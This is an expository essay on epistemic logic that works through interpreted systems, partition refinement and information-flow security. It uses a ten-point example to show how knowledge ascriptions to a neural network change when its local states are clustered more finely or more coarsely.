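# How knowledge ascriptions change when an agent's local states are refined or coarsened

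## What does it mean to say that a machine knows something?

Epistemic logic studies statements of the form "agent A knows that p". It began in philosophy, and *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) traces it to Georg Henrik von Wright's work of the early 1950s and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the first book on the subject. Computer scientists took it up in the 1980s, largely because they were already using the word "know". An engineer explaining why a network protocol works might say that once the sender gets the acknowledgement, it knows the packet has arrived and can delete its copy. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) pointed out that such remarks guided protocol design but were missing from the formal proofs, and they set out to give them an exact meaning.

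In the interpreted systems account, a machine knows a fact when the fact holds in every possible situation in which the machine would be in its current state. To apply this definition, someone has to specify the possible situations and a rule for when two states count as the same.

### Runs, points and local states

A *run* is one complete history of a system from its start onward. A *point* is a run together with a time, so it is one possible situation of the system. At each point every agent has a *local state*, which is the information the agent has access to there. Halpern and Moses call this the agent's view. In Fagin and colleagues' poker example, a run is one way the deal and the betting could go, and a player's local state at some moment consists of the cards in hand, the bets so far and whatever else the player has seen.

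Fagin and colleagues use a simpler system as their main worked example. A sender and a receiver share a line that sometimes loses messages. The sender starts with a bit, 0 or 1, and sends it every round until it receives an acknowledgement. Once the receiver has the bit, it sends an acknowledgement in every later round. The receiver has only three local states: nothing received, received 0, and received 1. Suppose the bit is 1, the first message is lost, the second arrives, and an acknowledgement arrives in round three. The receiver's state is then "nothing received" at times 0 and 1 and "received 1" at times 2 and 3.

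Two points are indistinguishable to an agent when its local state is the same at both. Indistinguishability is an equivalence relation, so it divides the set of all points into non-overlapping cells, and this division is the agent's *partition*. In the example, the receiver's partition has three cells, and the sender's partition of the same points has four (bit 0 or 1, acknowledgement received or not).

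The definition of knowledge is now short. An agent *knows p* at a point when p is true at every point in the agent's current cell. Writing s(x) for the agent's local state at point x, and K p for "the agent knows p":

K p holds at x if and only if p holds at every point y with s(y) = s(x).

The clause also applies when p itself involves knowledge, as in "the receiver knows the bit". Halpern and Moses use the term *ground fact* for a fact that doesn't involve anyone's knowledge, such as "the bit is 1".

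A receiver in the state "received 1" knows that the bit is 1, because the bit is 1 at every point where the receiver is in that state. In the state "nothing received", it does not know this, because the bit is 0 at some points where it is in that state. The receiver also never knows that its acknowledgement got through. In the run above, the acknowledgement has reached the sender by time 3 but not by time 2. The receiver is in the same state at both times, and that state never changes again.

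Since every point belongs to its own cell, an agent can know only what is true. Philosophers usually cite this property to distinguish knowledge from belief.

The definition also makes knowledge depend on the whole set of points. Suppose the line could flip a bit in transit as well as lose it. "Received 1" would then occur at some points where the sender's bit is 0, so the receiver would no longer know the bit, even in runs where every message came through intact and nothing inside the receiver was different. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* makes the general point that one generally cannot tell whether an agent knows something by inspecting its local state alone. The analyst also has to decide which runs are possible, and a mistake there will produce wrong verdicts even if the machine is examined carefully.

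### Knowledge as an external notion

In *What Can Machines Know?* (1986), Fagin, Halpern and Vardi compare two ways of ascribing knowledge to a machine. In the first, a machine knows p only if it contains a data structure that stores p, such as an entry in a database. In the second, which they adopt, a machine's knowledge depends on the information its state carries. They acknowledge that knowledge in this second sense is "external", in that a system designer uses it to reason about the system, but the process itself cannot use it to answer questions.

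Halpern and Moses say explicitly that a machine need not be aware of what it knows or do any computation to obtain it. Their extreme case is an agent that has the same view at every point. It cannot tell any point from another, but it still knows every fact that holds at all points of the system. By this standard, even inanimate objects such as bricks have knowledge, and Fagin and colleagues ascribe it to wires.

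Suppose a calculator's memory holds a 600-digit number whose smallest prime factor is q. The number has this smallest prime factor at every point where the memory holds it, so the calculator knows that the smallest prime factor is q, even if it has no means of factoring. This is an instance of the more general problem of logical omniscience, in which an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

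*Algorithmic Knowledge*, by Halpern, Moses and Vardi, adds a second notion of knowledge to the external one, for agents that must act on what they know. The agent's local state includes an algorithm that takes a statement and the rest of the local state and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of the statement when the answer is "Yes". "No" means that the agent does not know the statement to be true, not that it knows the statement to be false. The algorithm can be wrong. Halpern and colleagues call it sound if the agent has knowledge in the external sense whenever the answer is "Yes" and lacks it whenever the answer is "No". An unsound algorithm yields something closer to belief.

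Philosophers have objected to the external notion of knowledge because it implies omniscience, and because it implies that an agent which does not know p always knows that it does not. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi grant that both implications are controversial as claims about people, but deny that they are controversial as claims about the information a state carries. That seems right, as long as "the machine knows p" means only that an observer who could read the machine's local state, and who had the full list of points, could infer p. It does not mean that the machine uses p in producing its behaviour or could report p if asked.

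### Not knowing that p, and being ignorant whether p

In ordinary speech, "it doesn't know that p" suggests that the agent doesn't know whether p is true, but the definition also covers an agent that knows p is false. An agent doesn't know that p if p is false at even one point in its cell. If p is false at every point, the agent knows that p is false. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, give the example of someone who does not know that 1+1=3 because she knows that 1+1 is not 3. Some epistemologists equate ignorance with not knowing and so must call her ignorant, while several others refuse to.

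The narrower notion, which Kubyshkina and Petrolo take from van der Hoek and Lomuscio (2004), fits partitions well. An agent is *ignorant whether p* when its current cell contains both a point where p is true and a point where p is false. Such a pair in any one cell is called a *witness pair*, and one is enough to prove ignorance. Times 2 and 3 of the run above are a witness pair for the receiver's ignorance of whether its acknowledgement got through.

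| p within the agent's cell | Knows p | Knows not p | Ignorant whether p |
|---|---|---|---|
| true at every point | yes | no | no |
| false at every point | no | yes | no |
| true at some, false at others | no | no | yes |

An agent that does not know that p either knows that p is false or is ignorant whether p. "Does not know that p" and "ignorant whether p" therefore differ only at points where p is false. If p is true at the current point and the agent does not know it, the cell must contain another point where p is false, and the two points form a witness pair.

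Logicians also study unknown truths, where p is true and the agent does not know it. *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance* (2025) lists this among several kinds of ignorance that the philosopher Kit Fine distinguished. This kind can vary within a mixed cell, since it holds at the points where p is true and fails where p is false. Ignorance whether p, by contrast, is the same at every point of a cell, so an agent with a partition always knows when it is ignorant whether p. Fine's "Rumsfeld ignorance", being ignorant whether p without knowing that one is, therefore cannot occur for such an agent.

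Kubyshkina and Petrolo would find this account too coarse, because on their view a person can be ignorant for lack of a concept. William III of England, for example, could consider whether England might avoid war with France, but had no concept of nuclear war. Partitions can't represent this kind of ignorance, since they give the same verdict on any two statements that are true at exactly the same points. This omission is serious for people, but harmless when the question is what information a machine's state carries.

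### What is the local state of a neural network?

*Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* states that the framework makes no assumption about the nature of a local state, which need not record the agent's earlier states. Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan, in *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems*, allow anything from a plain list of variables to a richly structured representation. Even for the sender and receiver, Fagin and colleagues had to decide whether to count how often each message had been sent. They left the counts out because they wanted just enough detail for their analysis. Halpern and Moses mention several options for an ordinary processor: its complete history, its current state, the contents of its memory, or just the position of its program counter, which marks the next instruction. They require only that the same history always give the same view.

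A neural network offers at least as much choice of local state. It computes by passing numbers through successive layers of simple units, and the units' values for a given input are its activations. A run can be one possible course of events that leads to an input and an answer, and a natural point is the moment just before the answer. The local state at that point could be the full set of activations, but two inputs will rarely share exactly the same activations, so almost every point would get its own cell. It could be the activations of a single layer, but different layers carry different information, so someone must choose which layer to use. It could be a cluster label, where the analyst sorts activations into finitely many groups by one of several methods and keeps only the name of the group. Or it could be the output alone, which is all a user sees and which discards everything that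 led up to it. If the network is deterministic, all four meet Halpern and Moses's condition.

Other formal work on the beliefs of physical systems requires a similar choice. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025), an encoding function assigns each state of a network a set of interpretations, or ways the world could be, which together represent the network's beliefs. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) uses a map from a system's state to a probability distribution over an external world. In both cases, an interpreter supplies the map. Partitions leave the interpreter less to supply, because once the points and cells are fixed, a cell means whatever is true at every point in it. But the interpreter still has to choose the cells, so a statement that a network knows p is incomplete without the partition.

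### A system with ten points

In an example small enough to check by hand, a network reads a firm's records and then answers whether a certain customer has paid. Let p be the ground fact that the customer has paid. The example has ten points, each a possible situation at the moment of answering. Partition C divides them into five cells, which can be thought of as clusters of activations, and partition F divides them into seven.

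| Point | p | Network's output | Cell in C | Cell in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | "not p" | {1,2} | {1,2} |
| 2 | true | "not p" | {1,2} | {1,2} |
| 3 | true | "p" | {3} | {3} |
| 4 | true | "I don't know" | {4,5,9} | {4,5} |
| 5 | true | "I don't know" | {4,5,9} | {4,5} |
| 6 | true | "p" | {6,7,8} | {6,7} |
| 7 | false | "p" | {6,7,8} | {6,7} |
| 8 | false | "p" | {6,7,8} | {8} |
| 9 | false | "I don't know" | {4,5,9} | {9} |
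| 10 | false | "not p" | {10} | {10} |

F is a *refinement* of C, meaning that each cell of F lies inside a cell of C, and C is a *coarsening* of F. F splits C's cells {4,5,9} and {6,7,8} and leaves the other three unchanged. Points in the same cell of C always have the same output, but points with the same output can be in different cells. For example, the output is "not p" at 1, 2 and 10, but C puts 10 in a different cell from 1 and 2.

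Under C, the cell containing point 1 is {1,2}. Since p is true at both points, the network knows p at point 1, even though its output there is "not p". The definition allows this because knowledge depends only on what is true across the cell.

At point 4 the cell is {4,5,9}. The customer has paid at 4 and 5 but not at 9, so 4 and 9 are a witness pair and the network does not know whether p. Its output here, "I don't know", agrees with that verdict.

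At point 10 the network knows that the customer has not paid, because its cell is {10} and p is false there. So it does not know that p, but it is not ignorant about p either. This result depends on the cell having only one member, since such a cell cannot contain a witness pair. If there were one more possible situation with the same local state, in which the customer had paid, the network would be ignorant at 10.

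## What happens to knowledge when local states are made finer or coarser?

At point 4 of the example, the network knows that the customer has paid if its local states are the cells of F, but is ignorant whether the customer has paid if they are the cells of C. The network, the records and the payment are the same in both cases. At point 3, the network knows under either partition that the customer has paid. A short theorem explains the difference. When an agent's cells are split, it keeps all its knowledge of ground facts and may gain more, so merging cells can remove such knowledge but never add to it.

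### The result and its proof

C(x) is the cell of C that contains the point x, and F(x) is the cell of F that contains x. F refines C exactly when F(x) is a subset of C(x) for every x. Suppose F refines C and p is any ground fact.

1. If the agent knows p at x under C, it knows p at x under F. Knowing p under C means that p is true at every point of C(x). Every point of F(x) is also a point of C(x), so p is true at every point of F(x).
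2. If the agent is ignorant whether p at x under F, it is ignorant whether p at x under C. Ignorance under F means that F(x) contains a witness pair. Both points of the pair also belong to C(x), so the same pair proves ignorance under C.

As the cells shrink, the agent can gain knowledge of ground facts but can't lose any, so the relationship is monotonic. This also applies to "not p", since it is a ground fact too. The proof assumes that p is true at the same points under every partition. That assumption may not hold for statements that mention knowledge, so they need separate treatment.

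The result also has a form in terms of sets. Let [p] be the set of points where p is true, and let K_C(p) be the set of points where the agent knows p under C. A cell that lies wholly inside [p] contributes all of its points to K_C(p), and any other cell contributes none. K_C(p) is therefore the union of the cells of C that lie inside [p]. Since each cell of C is itself a union of cells of F,

K_C(p) ⊆ K_F(p) ⊆ [p].

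In the example, [p] is {1,2,3,4,5,6}. The cells of C inside it are {1,2} and {3}, so K_C(p) is {1,2,3}. F also has the cell {4,5} inside [p], so K_F(p) is {1,2,3,4,5}. Similarly, K_C(not p) is {10} and K_F(not p) is {8,9,10}.

| Points | p | Verdict under C | Verdict under F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | true | knows p | knows p |
| 4, 5 | true | ignorant whether p | knows p |
| 6 | true | ignorant whether p | ignorant whether p |
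| 7 | false | ignorant whether p | ignorant whether p |
| 8, 9 | false | ignorant whether p | knows not p |
| 10 | false | knows not p | knows not p |

All four knowledge verdicts under C persist. Of the six verdicts of ignorance, those at points 4, 5, 8 and 9 change to knowledge, while those at 6 and 7 stay the same. The verdict "does not know that p" changes at fewer points, because at 8 and 9 the network comes to know that the customer has not paid, so it still does not know that the customer has paid. No refinement can change that verdict at a point where p is false, because an agent can know only what is true.

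Conversely, if an agent keeps all its knowledge of ground facts when its partition changes from C to F, then F must refine C. Hunt, Sands and Stucki (2022) prove a version of this in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* for functions that reveal something about their input. For partitions, the argument is short if any set of points counts as a ground fact. At x, the agent knows under C that the current point is in C(x). If it still knows this under F, then F(x) must lie inside C(x). A change that is not a refinement can still preserve knowledge of a particular fact. Merging the cells {1,2} and {3} would leave every verdict about p unchanged, although the network at point 3 would no longer know that it was at point 3.

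### Which splits end ignorance

An agent knows whether p at a point x when p has the same truth value at every point in the cell of x. Refining the agent's local states can only remove points from that cell, so it preserves this knowledge. If the agent doesn't know whether p at x, the cell contains a point where p is true and a point where p is false. The agent remains ignorant after a refinement exactly when the new cell of x still contains two such points.

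To check this, we only need to look at pairs that include x. A mixed cell contains some point that differs from x on p, and that point forms a witness pair with x. So the agent stays ignorant at x if and only if x still shares its cell with at least one such point. In C's cell {6,7,8}, point 6 differs from both 7 and 8 on p. F moves 8 into another cell but leaves 7 with 6, so the network stays ignorant at 6. The ignorance at 8 ends, because 8 differs only from 6 and F separates them. In the cell {4,5,9}, the customer has failed to pay only at 9. Splitting it into {4,9} and {5} would give the network knowledge at 5 and leave it ignorant at 4 and 9. F instead separates 9 from both 4 and 5, which ends the ignorance at all three points.

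Merging cells can also destroy knowledge. The network's output depends only on its cell in C, so grouping the points by output gives a coarsening of C with the cells {1,2,10}, {3,6,7,8} and {4,5,9}. Each of these cells contains a witness pair, so under this partition the network does not know whether p at any of the ten points. Even a user who had the full list of points could not infer from any of the three answers alone whether the customer had paid.

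If an analyst finds knowledge with a coarse clustering, that finding holds under every finer clustering of the same points. A finding of ignorance under a coarse clustering is much weaker evidence, because the clustering may have discarded a distinction present in the activations.

### The finest and the coarsest view

Halpern and Moses describe the finest and coarsest views an agent can have. The finest is the *complete-history* view, which consists of everything the agent has observed so far. Any other view is determined by this history, so the complete-history partition refines all the others and gives the agent at least as much knowledge of ground facts as any other view does. With the coarsest view, which is the same at every point, the agent knows only the facts that hold at all points of the system. Halpern and Moses note that an agent knows these facts under every view. This also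 follows from the theorem, since every partition refines the one with a single cell.

Even with complete histories, some points usually share a cell. In the sender and receiver example, any history the receiver might have could also occur in a run where the line lost every acknowledgement. So even with its complete history the receiver never knows that an acknowledgement got through, and by the theorem it doesn't know this under any coarser view either. Halpern and Moses use the complete-history view for impossibility proofs for much the same reason. In general, if processors cannot perform an action with the knowledge their full histories give them, they cannot perform it at all. Halpern and Moses use coarse views for the opposite purpose, because an efficient protocol may exist if very little information is enough for an action.

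The table below lists partitions of the ten points from coarsest to finest, each refining the one above it. The last row gives every point its own cell, as if no two situations had the same history.

| Partition | Points where it knows p | Points where it knows not p | Points where it is ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Output only | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| F | 5 | 3 | 2 |
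| Every point alone | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The last row would show no ignorance whatever p was, so how fine to make the division is a question in its own right.

### Adding a clock, then a memory

A standard series of refinements comes from giving an agent more memory. Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, start from a system that moves through a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, where the agent makes an observation O(s) in each state s. They then define three kinds of local state at time m:

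- *observation*: O(sₘ), the current observation alone;
- *clock*: the pair (m, O(sₘ)), the current observation with the time;
- *synchronous perfect recall*: the whole sequence O(s₀), …, O(sₘ).

The last entry of the sequence is the current observation, and the sequence's length gives the time. Two points with the same sequence therefore have the same clock state, and two points with the same clock state have the same observation. So the partition by sequence refines the partition by clock state, which refines the partition by observation.

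The receiver example shows what each step adds. Suppose the receiver's observation is which of its three states it is in, and let q mean that an acknowledgement has reached the sender. In the earlier run, where the bit arrived in round two, times 2 and 3 were a witness pair for q, so with observation alone the receiver does not know at either time whether q is true.

A clock distinguishes those two points, but the receiver still does not know at time 2 whether q is true, because it cannot rule out a run in which the bit arrived in round one and an acknowledgement got through in round two. With perfect recall, it can rule out that run because it remembers having nothing at time 1. It has therefore not yet sent an acknowledgement, so at time 2 it knows that q is false. At time 3 it does not know whether q is true, even with perfect recall, because the line may have delivered or lost its first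 acknowledgement.

The series also affects what an analyst can conclude from model checkers, which are programs that automatically test whether a statement holds throughout a system. Of the four epistemic model checkers that Huang and van der Meyden list, only MCK supported all three kinds of local state, while the other three worked with observation alone. If one of those three shows that an agent knows a ground fact, the agent would also know it with a clock or a memory, but if it shows that the agent does not know the fact, that result holds only for an agent without either.

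An agent with more memory knows at least as much at each point, but it doesn't necessarily *learn* more. To learn p is to know p now and not to have known it just before, and the second condition becomes harder to satisfy as memory improves. A perfect-recall agent never forgets, whereas an agent with only its current observation can know a fact, lose it and learn it again. *Learning is Change in Knowledge*, which deals with security policies that change over time, defines security by what an attacker learns. It notes that a program may be secure against an attacker with perfect recall but insecure against a weaker one. Suppose a program prints a password while the policy allows it, and prints it again after the policy forbids it. An attacker who remembers the first printing learns nothing from the second, while one who has forgotten it learns the password at a forbidden time. The theorem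 still holds, because the attacker with the better memory knows at least as much throughout.

### What has to stay fixed

The proof requires that the two partitions be of the same points and that p be true at the same points under both. Huang and van der Meyden's construction meets both conditions, because all three kinds of local state come from the same paths through the same system, and the truth of a ground fact depends only on the system's state.

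An agent can lose knowledge under a finer partition if new points are added. Suppose there is an eleventh point where the network's local state is the same as at point 3 but the customer has not paid. The cell {3} of partition F then becomes {3,11}. The network knew p at point 3 under C but no longer knows it there, even though the new partition still divides the original ten points more finely than C does. The receiver lost its knowledge in the same way when the line could flip a bit, because that possibility added runs.

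If points disappear instead, the cells shrink, which affects knowledge at the remaining points as a refinement would. If we delete point 9 and otherwise leave C unchanged, the cell {4,5,9} becomes {4,5}, and the network now knows p at 4 and 5, just as it does under F. But no state has become finer, so it would be wrong to attribute the new knowledge to a better description of the network. An analyst who compares a coarse clustering of one set of inputs with a fine clustering of another could make the same mistake, because the change of inputs alone could explain a different verdict.

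The same caution applies to changes in the machine itself. The theorem covers an analyst who records more, or less, about a machine that stays as it is. If engineers give a robot a larger memory and the robot acts on what it remembers, its behavior and therefore its possible runs will change, so the theorem doesn't cover a comparison between the old robot and the new one. Splitting the clusters of a trained network over a fixed set of inputs meets the theorem's condition, but retraining the network generally doesn't.

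### Security and the lattice of information

Computer security researchers use the same partitions, but their agent is an observer who sees part of a system and tries to infer the rest, and they often want to keep that observer ignorant. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, laid the groundwork in 1953. As Hunt and colleagues recount, he observed that entropy measures how much information a source produces but does not identify that information, so two quite different sources can have the same entropy. He proposed representing the information itself by what is, in effect, a partition, and ordering partitions by how much they distinguish. Researchers rediscovered this structure several times, and Landauer and Redmond applied it to security and gave it its current name in *A lattice of information* (1993).

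It is a lattice because any partitions of the same points have a *common refinement*, the coarsest partition that refines all of them, and a *common coarsening*, the finest partition that all of them refine. Hunt and colleagues illustrate this with the colours red, orange, green and blue. One function reveals whether a colour is primary, which divides the colours into {red, blue} and {orange, green}. Another reveals whether it is a traffic-light colour, which separates blue from the rest. Neither refines the other. Their common refinement is {red}, {blue} and {orange, green}, which is what an observer of both functions could distinguish. Hunt and colleagues also test for refinement by checking whether one function's result can be computed from another's, which is possible exactly when the other reveals at least as much. In the ten-point example, a point's F-label determines its C-label, but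 the C-label {4,5,9} leaves two possible F-labels.

The lattice does not represent whether an observer ever receives an answer. Hunt and colleagues compare a program that returns 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones with a program that returns 1 for even numbers and runs forever on odd ones. Both programs divide the numbers into even and odd, but someone waiting for the second program never finds out that a number is odd.

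### When ignorance has to survive

In *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, Alur, Černý and Zdancewic define secrecy using witness pairs. A property is secret if every run of interest can be paired with another run that looks the same to the observer but in which the property has a different truth value. They record what the observer can infer as true, false or maybe, where "maybe" means the observer does not know whether the property holds.

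This definition causes trouble for a standard method of building software. Programmers often begin with a loose specification that allows many behaviours, then narrow it in stages until they have a program. They call each stage a refinement. *Information flow in systems with schedulers, Part II* (2013) likewise defines a concrete model as refining an abstract one if it has fewer behaviours. The final program does only what the specification allowed, but it can reveal more. If the specification allows two runs that look alike but differ on the secret, and the program keeps only one of them, it no longer contains the witness pair.

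Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, gives a small example. An observer can see the variable v but not the variable h. The specification is "choose any value for v". One permitted implementation is "set v to the value of h", which reveals h's value to the observer. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox, and *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits Jacob with showing in 1989 that a correct implementation can reveal information that its specification keeps hidden.

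Morgan's remedy is to track the set of values that h might have given what the observer has seen, which he calls the *shadow*. If h is 0, 1, 2 or 3 and the program sets v to the remainder of h divided by 2, the shadow becomes {0,2} when v is 0 and {1,3} when v is 1. These sets are cells of a partition. Morgan allows a step of program development only if each outcome of the new program has the same v and h as some outcome of the original, and its shadow includes every member of that original outcome's shadow. The shadow may therefore gain members but not lose them, which is the reverse of what happens to cells when a partition is refined.

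He also found that this approach requires an observer with perfect recall. Take a program that sets v to h, then sets v to 0, and then chooses any value for v. The second step can be dropped because the third overwrites its result. The third can then be implemented by leaving v unchanged, so one permitted implementation just sets v to h, which reveals h. Since an implementation may not reveal more than its specification, the original program must also reveal h, even though it overwrites v immediately. That is possible only if the observer remembers earlier values of v.

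Bigger shadows don't guarantee that a program is at least as safe. *A nondeterministic lattice of information* (Morgan 2015) shows this with two programs. The first picks x from {0,1} or from {2,3}, and the observer sees which set it used. The second does the same with {0,1} and {1,2,3}. Each of the second program's sets contains one of the first's, but the second program can reveal more if each program then prints x divided by 2, rounded down. An observer who sees the second program use {1,2,3} and print 0 knows that x is 1, while the first program never reveals x exactly. When x is 1, the first program's observer can't rule out 0, but the second program's observer sometimes can. The theorem excludes this case because it requires F(x) to lie inside C(x) at each point x.

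Alur and colleagues instead add a condition to the usual proof of correctness, which shows that the specification can match every step of the implementation. They also require the implementation to match every step of the specification, so that the runs that kept the observer ignorant still have counterparts in the implementation.

### Different uses of the word "refinement"

Reducing behaviours and refining states have the same effect on knowledge because both make cells smaller, but the first removes points from cells while the second splits the cells. In security, "refinement" can also have the opposite meaning. In the abstract of *A demonic lattice of information*, the more secure system refines the less secure one, so refinement makes the partition coarser.

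| What "refinement" means | What happens to the points and cells | Knowledge of ground facts | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer states | Cells split | stays | can end |
| Fewer behaviours | Points disappear | stays at the remaining points | can end |
| More security | Cells merge | can end | stays |

Usage in modal logic, which includes epistemic logic, agrees with the first row. *Modal Logic for Simulation, Refinement, and Mutual Ignorance* (van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues, 2025) uses "refinement" for the ways agents can become more informed and "simulation" for the ways they can become less informed.

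Real systems can combine the first two kinds. In *On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement*, Baumann, Dam and colleagues (2021) study steps from an abstract model to a more detailed one. Such a step can remove behaviours. It can also add variables, such as the time or the contents of a processor's cache (its small, fast memory), that let an observer distinguish more. In *A case study in information flow refinement for low level systems*, a simple program for managing cryptographic keys may leak information once the model includes cache and timing.

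Baumann and colleagues therefore require that no step give the observer knowledge that was unavailable in the abstract model. The abstract model may still disclose some secrets by design, as a password check does when it accepts or rejects a guess. Two pieces of a program can each satisfy this condition and still violate it when one runs after the other. To prevent this, they add further conditions on what must hold before and after each piece.

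## Which statements about knowledge keep their truth value, and which can flip?

The theorem for ground facts requires each fact to be true at the same points under every partition. "The network knows that the customer has paid" does not meet this condition, since it is true at points 1 to 3 under C and at points 1 to 5 under F. If an analyst splits the network's states, an observer can lose knowledge about the network even though the observer's own states do not change. Many statements about knowledge still behave like ground facts, and a reader can identify them by their form.

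### Positive formulas

A *positive formula* has no knowledge operator under a negation. *Positive Announcements* (van Ditmarsch, French and Hales, 2018) builds these formulas from ground facts and their negations, using only "and", "or" and "agent a knows that". "The network knows whether p" is positive because it means that the network knows that p or knows that not p. "The network does not know p" and "the network is ignorant whether p" are not positive.

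A conditional "if A, then B" means "not A, or B", so whether it is positive depends partly on the form of A. The honesty requirement "if the output is 'p', the network knows p" is positive because the output is a ground fact. Honesty requirements also include conditionals that are not positive, such as "if the output is 'I don't know', the network is ignorant whether p".

Suppose an analyst refines the partitions of any number of agents and leaves the others alone. Every positive formula that was true at a point x is still true at x. The proof is by induction, from simple formulas to complex ones:

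1. Ground facts and their negations are true at the same points as before.
2. If two formulas persist, so do their "and" and their "or".
3. Suppose φ persists, and agent a knew φ at x. Then φ was true at every point of a's old cell, and it is still true at all of them. The new cell lies inside the old one, so φ is true throughout the new cell and a still knows φ.

In step 3, the cell can only shrink and the set of points where φ is true can only grow, so an agent that knew φ before still knows it. If φ were "the network does not know p", that set could shrink, and the proof would fail.

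Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also prove a result in the opposite direction. If every cell in two models is finite, and every positive formula true at a given point of the first model is also true at a given point of the second, then the second model is a refinement of the first, in a sense of "refinement" that also allows the points to change.

Merging cells preserves the truth of *negative* formulas, which are built like positive ones but with "agent a considers it possible that" in place of "agent a knows that". For example, a negative formula can express that an agent doesn't know whether p, by saying that the agent considers both p and not p possible. The negation of a negative formula is equivalent to a positive one, so if merging made a negative formula false, undoing the merge would make a positive formula false, which cannot happen. In *Modal Logic for Simulation, Refinement, and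 Mutual Ignorance*, van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove this directly, by a similar induction.

Formulas that mix the two kinds can change in both directions. An example is "the network knows that the customer has paid, but does not know that it is at point 4". At point 4, this is false under C because the network does not know that the customer has paid. It becomes true under F, where the cell is {4,5}, and false again once every point has its own cell.

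### Common and distributed knowledge

A fact is *distributed knowledge* in a group if the members could infer it by pooling their information. This means it is true at every point that shares a cell with the current point in every member's partition. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This means it is true at every point reachable from the current point by a chain of steps, each within a single cell of some member's partition.

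*Learning What Others Know* (2021) treats distributed and common knowledge as ordinary knowledge operators, each with its own indistinguishability relation. For partitions, distributed knowledge is what a single agent would know if its partition were the common refinement of the members' partitions, and common knowledge is what it would know if its partition were their common coarsening.

Refining any member's partition refines each of these or leaves it unchanged, because smaller cells have smaller intersections, and every chain of steps through the new cells was already a chain through the old ones. Step 3 of the proof therefore applies to both kinds of group knowledge, so positive formulas may contain them. *Logical Obstruction to Set Agreement Tasks for Superset-Closed Adversaries* (2020) uses this wider definition of positive formulas.

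### Refinement modal logic

*Refinement Modal Logic* (Bozzelli, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2018) studies a broader notion of refinement, in which points may disappear or multiply. It matches points of the refined model with points of the original. Matched points must agree on all ground facts, and any situation an agent considers possible at a point in the refined model must match one the agent considered possible at the matching point of the original. Agents can therefore lose possibilities but not gain new ones. Splitting cells and deleting points both meet these conditions.

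Their logic adds an operator meaning "in every refinement". They show that any formula with this operator has an equivalent without it, although the equivalent may be far longer. So an analyst can, in principle, tell from the coarse model alone which statements would keep their truth value in every refinement. Ignorance of a ground fact never holds in every refinement. If p is true at the current point, deleting every other point is a refinement, and the agent then knows p.

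Bozzelli and colleagues use "positive" differently. If one of their positive formulas for an agent is true in the refined model, it is also true in the original.

Under the broader notion, distributed knowledge can change even when each agent's own knowledge does not. Suppose two agents both have the single cell {s,t}, and p is true at s but not at t. Even by pooling their information, they cannot know whether p is true. Now make two copies of each point. Let one agent's cells be {s₁,t₁} and {s₂,t₂}, and the other's {t₁,s₂} and {t₂,s₁}. Individually, the agents still do not know whether p is true, but at s₁ their cells have only s₁ in common, so they would know p if they pooled their information.

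The original model counts as a refinement of the copied one, so refining a model can destroy distributed knowledge. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) gives another such pair of models, which agree on all individual and common knowledge but not on distributed knowledge. Refinement cannot destroy distributed knowledge if the points stay the same and only the cells change.

### Knowing that one does not know

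An agent with a partition always knows when it does not know something, so at point 4 under C the network knows that it does not know p. Under F it knows p, so it can no longer know that it doesn't. Formally, this is a loss of knowledge under refinement, but it occurs because the statement the network knew under C, that it does not know p, is false under F.

For a single agent, "knows that it does not know p" is true exactly when "does not know p" is true. Splitting cells can therefore make both statements false, but merging cells cannot make either false.

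Telling an agent about its own ignorance can have the same effect. Van Ditmarsch (2020) explains in *To Be Announced* that if someone informs you that a fact is true and that you don't know it, you then know it. Suppose someone truthfully tells the network, "The customer has paid and you do not know it." Under C this is true only at points 4, 5 and 6, so the network can rule out the others. Its cells become {4,5} and {6}, and it now knows that the customer has paid, so the announcement that was true when made is now false. A positive formula, by contrast, stays true after someone truthfully announces it.

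van Ditmarsch and colleagues draw a practical lesson about evidence. An observer can often verify knowledge directly, for example by watching a message arrive. To verify that an agent lacks knowledge, the observer has to assume that no hidden channel exists. In a clustered network, the hidden channel would be a distinction that the clustering discarded.

### An auditor who sees only the outputs

With two agents, an observer can lose knowledge without any change in what the observer sees. Suppose an auditor sees only the network's output. The auditor's cells are then the same as in the earlier grouping by output: {1,2,10} for "not p", {3,6,7,8} for "p" and {4,5,9} for "I don't know". They stay the same whether the analyst describes the network by C or by F.

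| Network's output | Auditor's verdict if the network's states are C | Auditor's verdict if they are F |
|---|---|---|
| "not p" | knows that the network knows whether p | knows that the network knows whether p |
| "p" | cannot tell whether the network knows whether p | cannot tell whether the network knows whether p |
| "I don't know" | knows that the network is ignorant whether p | knows that the network knows whether p |

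When the output is "I don't know", the auditor reaches opposite conclusions under C and F. Under C, the network doesn't know whether p at 4, 5 or 9, so the auditor knows that the output fits the network's information. Under F, the network knows p at 4 and 5 and knows not p at 9, so the auditor knows that the network knows whether p.

The auditor also loses some knowledge. Under C, the auditor knows that the network does not know p. Under F, the network knows p at 4 and 5 but not at 9, so the auditor can no longer tell whether the network knows p. Bozzelli and colleagues make the general point that as some agents become less uncertain, others may become more uncertain about how much those agents have learned.

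For the output "not p", the statement "the auditor knows that the network knows whether p" had to remain true, because it is a positive formula and refining either partition cannot make a true positive formula false. The auditor does not know which answer the network has, because the network knows p at 1 and 2 and knows not p at 10.

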